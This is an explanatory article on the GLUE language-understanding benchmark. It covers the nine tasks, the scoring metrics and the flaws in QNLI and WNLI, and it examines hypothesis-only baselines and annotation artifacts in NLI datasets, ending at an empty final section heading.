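# The GLUE benchmark: what it measures, its known shortcuts, and simplified versions for small language models

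## What GLUE contains and how its score is computed

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, is a benchmark for computer models that process English text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and scoring rules that lets research groups compare their models on equal terms. GLUE has nine tasks, each of which requires a judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions on a website ask the same thing. The GLUE score is the average of the nine results. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark, which became the standard test of general language understanding. *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced a harder successor, reported that the best models had overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE.

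Most models evaluated on GLUE learn in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns regularities of the language from a large body of unlabelled text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. Each GLUE task has a training set for fine-tuning, a development set for comparing versions of a model, and a test set for the final score.

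Four of the nine tasks use a format called natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", from a transcribed conversation, contradicts the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), who give this example in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that NLI isolates language understanding because the system only has to pick a label. Translation and dialogue depend on understanding too, but a translation system also has to produce a whole sentence, so it is hard to tell which part of the job caused a failure.

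People use the same knowledge of language for every task, but when Wang and colleagues created GLUE, most models were built for a single task and did badly on text from other sources. A one-task benchmark can hide that weakness, so they chose nine tasks that differ in kind, genre and especially the amount of training data, which ranges from about 393,000 examples down to 635. They included small tasks deliberately, because a model trained from scratch can learn little from a few thousand examples. They expected that only models that carry over knowledge from pretraining or other tasks would do well on all nine.

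An earlier collection, SentEval, had a similar aim, but it could evaluate only models that turn each sentence separately into a list of numbers. Many of its tasks were variations on sentiment analysis, and models had nearly solved some of the others. GLUE works with any model that can take one or two sentences and return a prediction. Its nine tasks use existing datasets that the field already regarded as challenging, so it inherited any defects they had.

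### The nine tasks

The training sizes in the table come from *GLUE*, the page where the company Hugging Face distributes the data. The question pair about Columbus comes from Hugging Face's viewer for the training examples.

| Task | Judgement | Example and correct answer | Source of the text | Training examples | Label balance | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | "many evidence was provided": unacceptable | Linguistics books and articles | 8,551 | 70.5% acceptable | Matthews correlation |
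| SST-2 | Is the opinion positive or negative? | "hide new secretions from the parental units": negative | Film reviews | 67,349 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | A report that the euro has passed $1.18, its "highest price" since the 1999 launch, paired with a version that has "highest level": equivalent | Online news | 3,668 | 68% equivalent | Accuracy and F1 |
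| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?", paired with a question about the reasons for calling him one: duplicate | The website Quora | 363,846 | 63% not duplicate | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off": 5.0 | Headlines, captions, NLI data | 5,749 | No classes; scores from 0 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
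| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy": neutral | Ten genres of speech and writing | 392,702 | A third each | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | "When did the third Digimon series begin?", paired with a sentence about the tone of the series: no | Wikipedia | 104,743 | Even | Accuracy |
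| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq": no | News, Wikipedia | 2,490 | Roughly even | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | Someone pulls a pin out of a carrot and "it had a hole"; "The carrot had a hole": yes | Fiction (test set) | 635 | Even in training, 65% "no" in the test set | Accuracy |

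The meaning of a GLUE score depends a good deal on how people labeled the data, and labeling methods differ widely across the nine datasets. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is the only task about grammar. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected 10,657 example sentences from 23 linguistics publications and kept the published acceptability judgments where they could. Linguists tend to write such examples so that an unacceptable sentence has only one fault. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. Warstadt and colleagues also limited the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in a large British corpus, editing sentences by hand where necessary, so "unscrews easily" became "detaches easily".

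Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from film reviews, split them into phrases with a parser, and had online workers rate all 215,154 phrases on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 is the version with only two labels. Socher and colleagues counted 6,920 full training sentences after dropping the neutral ones, so about nine in ten of GLUE's 67,349 training items must be fragments, like the one in the table. The development and test sets, with 872 and 1,821 items, match their counts of full sentences.

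The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) comes from clusters of news stories about the same events. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) used simple rules and a trained classifier to select likely pairs, each with at least three words in common, and then asked human raters whether the two sentences meant the same thing. Raters could accept pairs in which one sentence had extra detail, because requiring full equivalence would have left little except near-identical sentences. Two raters agreed 84% of the time on average, and a third settled their disagreements.

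Quora Question Pairs (QQP) grew out of a problem on the question-and-answer site Quora, where users keep posting questions that already have answers. The task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Quora released about 400,000 pairs, and the Center for Data Innovation gave as a typical duplicate two differently worded questions about whether to learn Python or Java first. In the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, selected its pairs from the English data of competitions held between 2012 and 2017. Wang and colleagues describe the scale as 1 to 5, but the labels in the distributed data run from 0 to 5. They also list 7,000 training pairs, which is close to the combined size of the training and development sets.

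MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference Corpus, is the largest task and the only one with three classes. Williams and colleagues took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. This procedure makes the three labels equally common, but it also leaves annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. Only five of the genres have training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" set on the other five, with 2,000 examples per genre, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017). GLUE uses both sets, so half of the MNLI score comes from genres that are not in the training set.

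The remaining inference tasks have two labels, entailment and not entailment. Wang and colleagues made QNLI from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which annotators had written questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph, choosing the pairs so that similarity to the question would not reliably identify the answer. In half of the cases, the sentence most similar to the question does not contain the answer. In the other half it does, but another sentence is almost as similar. RTE, short for Recognizing Textual Entailment, combines data from four of the annual entailment competitions, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "not entailment". WNLI adapts the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose sentences contain a pronoun that can be resolved only from context. One example is "I stuck a pin through a carrot. When I pulled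 the pin out ...", where "it" could refer to the pin or the carrot. GLUE replaces the pronoun with each candidate, and the model must decide whether the original text entails the resulting sentence.

### Metrics for unbalanced labels

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, works well when the labels are about equally common, but in CoLA a program that answers "acceptable" to every sentence gets 70.5% right without knowing any grammar. GLUE therefore uses F1 and the Matthews correlation on the unbalanced tasks.

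Both formulas start from four counts. Call one label positive, for instance "duplicate" in QQP. True positives (TP) are positive examples that the model labels positive, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are negative examples that the model labels negative, and false positives (FP) are those it wrongly labels positive. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's positive answers that are right. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the positive examples that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

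F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1. A perfect model scores 1, and answers unrelated to the true labels score 0 on average, however unbalanced the labels are. If a model gives the same answer every time, the fraction becomes 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

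In an invented test of 1,000 sentences, 700 are acceptable. A model accepts 630 of those 700 and rejects 150 of the 300 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 78%, against 70% for a program that always answers "acceptable". Its F1 is 85.1, against 82.4 for that program. Only the Matthews correlation, at 0.44 against 0, makes it easy to see the difference between some grammatical knowledge and none.

F1 also ignores true negatives, so its usefulness depends on which label is the positive one. In QQP the positive label is the rarer one. A program that always answers "not duplicate" has an accuracy of about 63% but an F1 of zero, so F1 correctly penalises it. In MRPC the positive label is the more common one. Always answering "equivalent" gives an accuracy of about 68% and an F1 of about 81, so adding F1 raises the score of a program that has learned nothing. Warstadt and colleagues had already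 noted in a footnote that accuracy and F1 both favour classifiers that lean towards the majority class. Wang and colleagues reported both metrics on MRPC because that was common practice, and anyone who builds a new version of GLUE could reasonably drop the practice there.

STS-B is scored with the Pearson and Spearman correlations because its answers are numbers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and human scores fit a straight line. The Spearman correlation compares their rank order, so a model whose scores are all too high can still do well if it orders the sentence pairs correctly. The Matthews correlation is the Pearson correlation applied to yes-or-no variables.

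### Shortcuts, floors and ceilings

A shortcut is a cue in a dataset that lets a model predict the right label without the ability the task is meant to test. For example, if most contradictory hypotheses in a dataset contained the word "not", a model could label most of them correctly without comparing them with their premises.

The floor of a task is the score a model can reach without the tested ability. The simplest estimate is the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. For MNLI, Williams and colleagues measured it at 36.5% on the matched test set and 35.6% on the mismatched one, slightly above one in three. This is a lower estimate because any shortcut raises the floor further, by an amount that is unknown until someone looks for the shortcut.

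The ceiling is the highest score that the labels allow. It is usually below 100 because people disagree about language and datasets contain mistakes. For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues asked five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. The students' majority verdict matched the printed label on 87% of sentences, for a Matthews correlation of 0.713. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that about two of the thirteen percentage points of disagreement come from errors in converting the source documents to text, and the other eleven from missing context and differences of dialect. They call the result a rough upper bound. A sample of 200 sentences leaves a wide margin of error, and a model trained on 8,551 labelled examples may learn some habits of the labellers that the students did not share. Still, a CoLA score in the low 70s is about as good as trained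 humans manage, even though it looks low next to an SST-2 score in the 90s.

### Working out the average

Wang and colleagues multiply every metric by 100. If a task has two metrics, they average those first. They then take the macro-average of the nine task scores, so each task counts for one ninth of the final score, whatever its size.

Their best baseline serves as an example of how the score is computed. It is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, with attention and ELMo added. Attention compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other. ELMo, a pretraining method, represents each word by the internal states of language models trained on a large corpus, so a word's representation depends on the sentence it appears in. They trained this model on all the tasks jointly. For comparison, the right-hand column of the table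 gives the score for always choosing the majority label, calculated from the label balances above.

| Task | Reported test results | Task score | Always the majority label (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50 |
| MRPC | 78.0 and 84.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| QQP | 84.3 and 63.1 | 73.7 | 31.5 |
| STS-B | 74.2 and 72.3 | 73.25 | 0 |
| MNLI | 74.1 and 74.5 | 74.3 | 36 |
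| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 | 50 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 | 50 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | **70.0** | **about 40** |

The nine task scores add up to 630.25, and dividing by nine gives 70.03. The 40 in the last column is a rough figure, partly because the QQP test set has a different label balance from the training set. By that estimate, 70.0 is about halfway between the score for always guessing the most common label and a perfect score. The weakest baseline in the paper, which represents a sentence by averaging its word vectors, scored 58.9 overall and exactly 0 on CoLA.

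On WNLI, none of the baselines beat the 65.1% that comes from answering "not entailment" every time, which is correct for 95 of the 146 test examples. The GLUE paper therefore uses that majority prediction for all of them. Because the overall score averages nine tasks, WNLI adds 7.2 points to every model in the paper's main results. Leaving it out would raise the best baseline from 70.0 to 70.6 and lower the word-averaging model from 58.9 to 58.1, so including WNLI makes the weaker model look closer to the best one.

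Because all tasks have equal weight, one answer on WNLI, which has 146 test examples, moves the GLUE score as much as about 135 answers on MNLI, which has almost 20,000. Small tasks can also decide a comparison between two models. Joint training on all tasks raised the score of the model with attention and ELMo from 66.5 to 70.0, and the GLUE paper presents this kind of gain as evidence for sharing knowledge across tasks. Most of the gain came from STS-B, where the score rose from 54.0 to 73.25, accounting for 2.1 of the 3.5 points. RTE and MRPC supplied most of the rest, while CoLA, QQP and MNLI got slightly worse. These results fit the prediction in the paper that tasks with little data would benefit most from joint training, but they don't fit a general improvement in understanding. The average alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

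The GLUE average combines accuracies, where random guessing scores 50 or 33, with correlations, where it scores 0. A ten-point gain therefore counts the same on CoLA, which uses a correlation, as on SST-2, which uses accuracy, even though it covers a tenth of the range between guessing and a perfect score on CoLA and a fifth on SST-2.

### Flaws in QNLI and WNLI

Wang and colleagues reported two defects in their own data. One was in the first release of QNLI, where a construction flaw let developers recast the task as an easier one and solve that instead. Wang and colleagues then issued a corrected version, so scores on the early release, and GLUE averages that include them, are not comparable with later ones. The early release has about 108,000 training pairs and the current one has 104,743, which helps to identify the version.

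Some hypotheses in the WNLI development set also occur in the training set with the opposite label. A model that has memorised the training examples will therefore get the matching development examples wrong, and can score far below chance. Two of the jointly trained baselines scored 9.9% on the development set, or 7 right out of 71. The best baseline overall scored 22.5%, while always guessing the more common label would have scored about 56%.

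This matters for researchers, who often work from development scores because the GLUE website keeps the test labels private and limits each user to two submissions a day. On the development sets, the best baseline averages 67.3. Replacing its WNLI result with majority guessing raises the average to 71.1. This difference of nearly four points comes from a quirk in 71 examples and is larger than the whole gain from joint training. A low WNLI development score is a sign of memorisation and almost no evidence of how well a model handles pronouns.

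### The diagnostic set

Alongside the nine tasks, Wang and colleagues published about 1,100 NLI examples that they wrote themselves. These examples do not count towards the average. Developers test their MNLI-trained model on them to find out which kinds of inference it gets right.

The authors took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited them slightly to bring out a chosen phenomenon. They then labelled each pair twice, with either sentence as the premise. The examples carry tags from four broad categories, and some carry several:

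- Lexical semantics concerns the meanings of words. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", and the reverse does not hold.
- Predicate-argument structure concerns who did what to whom. "Jake broke the vase" entails that the vase broke; it does not entail that Jake did.
- Logic covers negation, quantifiers, numbers and time. Someone with no pet squirrels has no happy pet squirrels, but may well have a dog.
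- Knowledge covers facts and common sense. Good hikes around Mount Fuji are good hikes in Japan.

The labels are uneven, with 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so the authors score the set with R3, a version of the Matthews correlation for three classes. With N examples in all, C of them correct, and t and p standing for the number of true and predicted examples of each class, it is

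R3 = (C × N − Σ t × p) / √[(N² − Σ p²)(N² − Σ t²)]

where each sum runs over the three classes. As with the two-class version, 1 is perfect and 0 is what unrelated answers earn.

On the hand-made examples, the best baseline scored 28 on a scale of 100. Six language-processing researchers, who labelled a sample of 100 examples, averaged 80. Because they were experts and the sample was small, the 80 doesn't measure how well ordinary readers would do, but the 52-point gap is wide enough to allow for considerable error. The baseline that scored 28 was trained separately on each task. A jointly trained version of the same design had the highest average on the main benchmark, 70.0, but scored only 22 on these examples.

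High scores on parts of the diagnostic set also need careful interpretation. The model that scored 28 overall scored 85 on universal quantification, the category of examples with words like "all" and "every". The GLUE paper found that reacting to such words was often enough to get these examples right. It recommends using the set to compare different models on the same category, not to compare one model's scores across categories.

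Crowd-written NLI data was already known to contain artifacts, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the diagnostic set's labels can be predicted from its hypotheses alone. They trained two simple text classifiers on hypotheses without premises, one from SNLI, an older NLI corpus built on image captions, and one from MNLI, and applied both to the diagnostic hypotheses. The SNLI classifier got 32.7% right and the MNLI classifier 36.4%. Chance is 33.3%, and always answering "entailment" would have scored 42%. The patterns that reveal labels in the two crowd-written corpora evidently do not help on the diagnostic set. The test could not detect a pattern peculiar to the diagnostic set, since neither classifier was trained on it, but such a pattern is less likely because the set uses each sentence both as premise and as hypothesis. Wang and colleagues reported no such check for the nine tasks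 that make up the GLUE score.

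## Checking whether half of the input gives the answer away

In 2018, two research groups published this check for MNLI. They trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, and the classifiers picked the right label far more often than they would have by guessing. A model that sees only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline, and in NLI it is usually called a hypothesis-only baseline. It should do no better than guessing, because whether "A boy is crying" is true depends on the premise, and nothing in the hypothesis itself should favour one label over another.

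The hypotheses carry traces of their labels because of how people wrote them. For each premise, a worker invented one hypothesis per label, a procedure MNLI took from SNLI, an older caption-based corpus of about 570,000 pairs. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggested that workers saved time by using a few recipes. In one of their SNLI examples, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker made the scene vaguer, writing that at least three people are on a loading dock. For neutral, the worker added a purpose, writing that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker added a "not", writing that she is not taking money for any of them.

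Annotators probably picked up some of these habits from their instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment with two dogs running through a field and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in the corpus. In the neutral example, the puppies were running "to catch a stick", a purpose the premise didn't mention.

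The fault is in the distribution of the examples, not in any single one, so a person reading them one at a time is unlikely to notice it, but a classifier trained on half a million of them will learn it.

### Running the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set the test out in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep, for instance the hypothesis.
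2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

A score well above the majority baseline means that the visible half predicts the label. Step 3 matters because an NLI model trained on complete pairs has never seen a hypothesis without its premise. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that such a model's answers could reflect the unfamiliar input as easily as any reliance on the hypothesis.

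Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% for the matched set and 52.3% for the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the baseline. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

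Stronger classifiers find more of the cues in the hypotheses. Using pretrained networks, Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% on SNLI hypotheses with BERT, and Elazar and colleagues reached 61.7% on MNLI hypotheses with a version of T5. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy that the cues make possible, and the best floor for a particular model comes from training a copy of that model on hypotheses alone. For MNLI, the floor is closer to 60% than to the majority baseline's 36%. The best baseline in the GLUE paper scored 74.3% on MNLI, which is 38 points above the majority baseline but only about 13 above the T5 hypothesis-only score.

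### Finding the telling words

To see which words the classifiers could be using, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is the share expected if the word and the label were independent. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a positive value means the two occur together more often than chance predicts.

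For example, "nobody" occurs in 592 hypotheses among the 133,629 SNLI training pairs analysed in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025). If a third of all pairs are contradictions, about 197 of these should be contradictions by chance, but 93% are, or about 551. The ratio of 551 to 197 is about 2.8, and its base-2 logarithm is about 1.48. With three equally common labels, the highest possible value of this logarithm is log₂ 3, or 1.58.

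Raw PMI is unreliable for rare words, because a word that occurs once appears with only one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. The last column shows the result of adding 100 to each word's count with each label.

| Word | Label | Hypotheses containing it | Share with that label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Contradiction | 592 | 93% | 1.48 | 1.13 |
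| sleeping | Contradiction | 1,747 | 84% | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| consuming | Entailment | 10 | 80% | 1.26 | 0.06 |

The smoothing nearly removes "consuming", whose score is based on ten sentences, and ranks "sleeping" above "Nobody" because "sleeping" is three times as common. In a small dataset, a smoothing constant of 100 would outweigh nearly every word's actual count, so anyone who applies the method to a cut-down version of GLUE should lower it.

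On the full data, negations such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" indicate contradiction. "Sleeping" does too, because it is incompatible with almost any activity in a photograph, and so does "cat", probably because so many of the captions are about dogs. The words "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" are associated with neutral hypotheses, since they add details the premise neither confirms nor rules out. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer. The median one in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

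No single word gives away many of the answers. In MNLI, the five words most indicative of contradiction each occur in 0.1% to 7.6% of contradictions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, explained more with short patterns of words that may contain gaps. In SNLI, hypotheses containing "in this picture" are labeled entailment 96% of the time, and those containing "video games" are labeled contradiction 85% of the time. A classifier that saw only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to the 67.2% of their hypothesis-only fastText model, so surface phrases can explain most of a hypothesis-only model's accuracy.

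### Datasets where the test found little

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network that reads the hypothesis in both directions. For some datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. For others, people judged existing pairs, or a program converted data from another task. The table lists the datasets by size. The MNLI figures are for the matched development set, and the rest are for test sets.

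| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Labelled pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written to fit a label | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | Written to fit a label | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
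| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Relative to the majority baseline, the gains are largest on datasets for which people wrote sentences on request, at about 100% on SNLI and 57% on MNLI. The next largest is 32%, on SPR. This fits the explanation based on workers' habits, although in percentage points SPR gains slightly more than MNLI. Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend among the other datasets. Size may matter, though, because the four datasets with no gain are the four smallest. On each of them the network gave the majority label every time, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn any cue that was there.

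*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and applied it to SICK. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.625, where 0.5 is chance, which is evidence that SICK hypotheses carry information about their labels. On DPR, which replaces pronouns with nouns much as WNLI does, the best published model that saw both sentences also scored at chance, so a chance score from half the input is very weak evidence that the half doesn't give the answer away.

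RTE and WNLI also have very little training data, so a classifier trained from scratch is unsuitable for them. Elazar and colleagues found that pretrained models given only the RTE hypotheses beat the majority baseline by up to 10.5 points.

When the network beats the majority baseline, the cause also needs checking. In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the sentences this made ungrammatical tended to be labelled "not entailed", so the network could use grammar to predict the label. In SPR, many hypotheses state that something was sentient. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which is knowledge about the world. Using that knowledge avoids inference from the premise, but it is hardly a sign of an artifact from the annotation process.

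### Scores on the hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues called the test examples that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone "easy" and the rest "hard". They then tested three leading NLI models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

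The drop is real, but the hard subset contains exactly those examples on which the cues point to the wrong label, so the fastText classifier would score zero there. DIIN's 72.7% must therefore come largely from the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on models that judge the failures of AI agents, calculates the difference in accuracy between a model and a cue-based predictor as gains (examples only the model gets right) minus losses (examples only the predictor gets right). On SNLI, DIIN gained about 24 points on examples that fastText missed and lost about 4 on examples that fastText got right, which the hard subset leaves out.

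Liu and colleagues built a stricter easy subset, in which every telltale pattern in a hypothesis points to the right label, and a stricter hard subset, in which every such pattern points to the wrong one. On MNLI, InferSent, a network without BERT-style pretraining, scored 92.7% on the easy set and 54.4% on the hard one, a gap of 38 points. For RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, the gap was 15 points. Weaker models evidently get more of their score from these cues. Plain MNLI accuracy is therefore least informative for small language models, and a hard subset is worth the little work it takes to make.

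### Attempts at repair

Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the giveaway examples from the training data would work. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in entailment and neutral examples, making it a cue for those labels. Deletion can also remove examples that teach valid relationships, such as that a dog is an animal. They thought it would be better to balance the cues across labels.

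Liu and colleagues tried deletion anyway, using multi-word patterns to limit the damage, and compared it with adversarial training. The adversarial method trains a second classifier to predict the label from the network's internal representation of the hypothesis, and trains the network to make this prediction harder. Another version gives extra weight to examples with the patterns when training the second classifier, and to examples without them when training the main classifier. The results below are all for InferSent.

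| Training method | SNLI: full | Easy | Hard | MNLI: full | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 | 70.4 | 92.7 | 54.4 |
| Deleting examples with patterns at least 70% tied to one label | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 57.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 91.1 | 54.7 |
| Adversarial with weighting | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 79.4 | 58.8 |

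Deletion left only 44% of the SNLI training set. Deleting the same number of examples at random lowered the hard score to 56.0, so choosing which examples to delete did help. Still, the gap between easy and hard scores narrowed mostly because easy scores fell. The weighted adversarial method gained 8 points on hard SNLI examples and lost 19 on easy ones. Some of the lost points were for answers the model had reached through the shortcut, but these figures don't show how many.

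Tests on other datasets are more revealing, because a cue that one group of workers left behind may be absent or misleading elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues weighted each training example by roughly 1 / P(label | hypothesis), so that an example counts for less the more easily its hypothesis reveals the label. Training DIIN this way on MNLI lowered its accuracy on matched MNLI from 76.2% to 71.5%, but raised it from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI, where MNLI's cues mislead, and from 56.7% to 58.4% on SICK. These gains are decent evidence that what the debiased model learned transfers better to other datasets, though 48.8% is still low for a three-way task.

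There is less evidence for small models. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used a related weighting on SNLI with a 14-million-parameter network. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The drop in agreement is hard to interpret because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, and even a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as it is right.

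### What a failed test leaves open

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI in which they put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each of the nine combinations stood for a label. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so the code doesn't raise the score of a model that sees only one half of the input, but a model that sees both halves can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

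Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They gave their hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model had solved 15% of the examples it previously got wrong. In one case, adding "camera" was enough to make the model label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, presumably because people in captions smile at cameras. They treat all of this gain as artifact, which is a little too strict. Another of their examples pairs "train", from a caption about a toy train, with the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys", where the noun does provide some real evidence. Words shared by the premise and hypothesis are a more common example of a cue that depends on both sentences.

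People still read too much into low scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter models score between 21 and 29 without the premise, below the random baseline of 33.3. It concludes that the data is robust against simple artifacts. But if those models were only prompted, not trained on the dataset's hypotheses, they could not have learned its particular cues. A model that answers "neutral" whenever it lacks a premise would also score below 33 on the F1 measure the paper uses.

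### Whether full-input models ignore the premise

Conversely, a high hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that a model given the full input ignores the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a student whose exercises contain accidental hints. The student has to use the hints if the questions are removed, but may well learn the subject properly when the whole page is visible.

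To test this, they chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became right. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara. To get both versions right, RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, had to change its answer from contradiction to entailment.

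On 300 edited SNLI examples, the model was right about 73% of the time. A model that followed the original cues would have scored close to zero. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six label changes, but only 42% when a neutral example became an entailment. The same model scored 91% on the unedited SNLI test set, about 18 points higher. Some of that gap may come from ambiguous edits, since the two annotators did not always agree. The "they don't" in the paper's title overstates these results, and the paper itself says that models overcome the artifacts in many cases but not all.

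Elazar and colleagues automated the idea. They take an example that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replace its premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are now unrelated, so the model should change its answer, and they count how often it does. Models trained on RTE changed their answer 97% to 100% of the time, and models trained on MNLI 46.9% to 81.8% of the time. Reading-comprehension models passed the test even though their datasets had strong partial-input cues. Finding out whether a model uses a cue therefore requires testing the model itself, not just running a partial-input baseline.

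The low MNLI figures may have another explanation. Workers wrote every neutral hypothesis in MNLI about its premise, so a model trained on MNLI gets no examples of unrelated sentences and may not have learned to label them "neutral". When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs to the training data, one model's rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. This fix is easy and worth trying, but the higher rate doesn't show that the model now reasons about premises, since it could pass just by detecting that two sentences share no words.

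### Evidence from recent models

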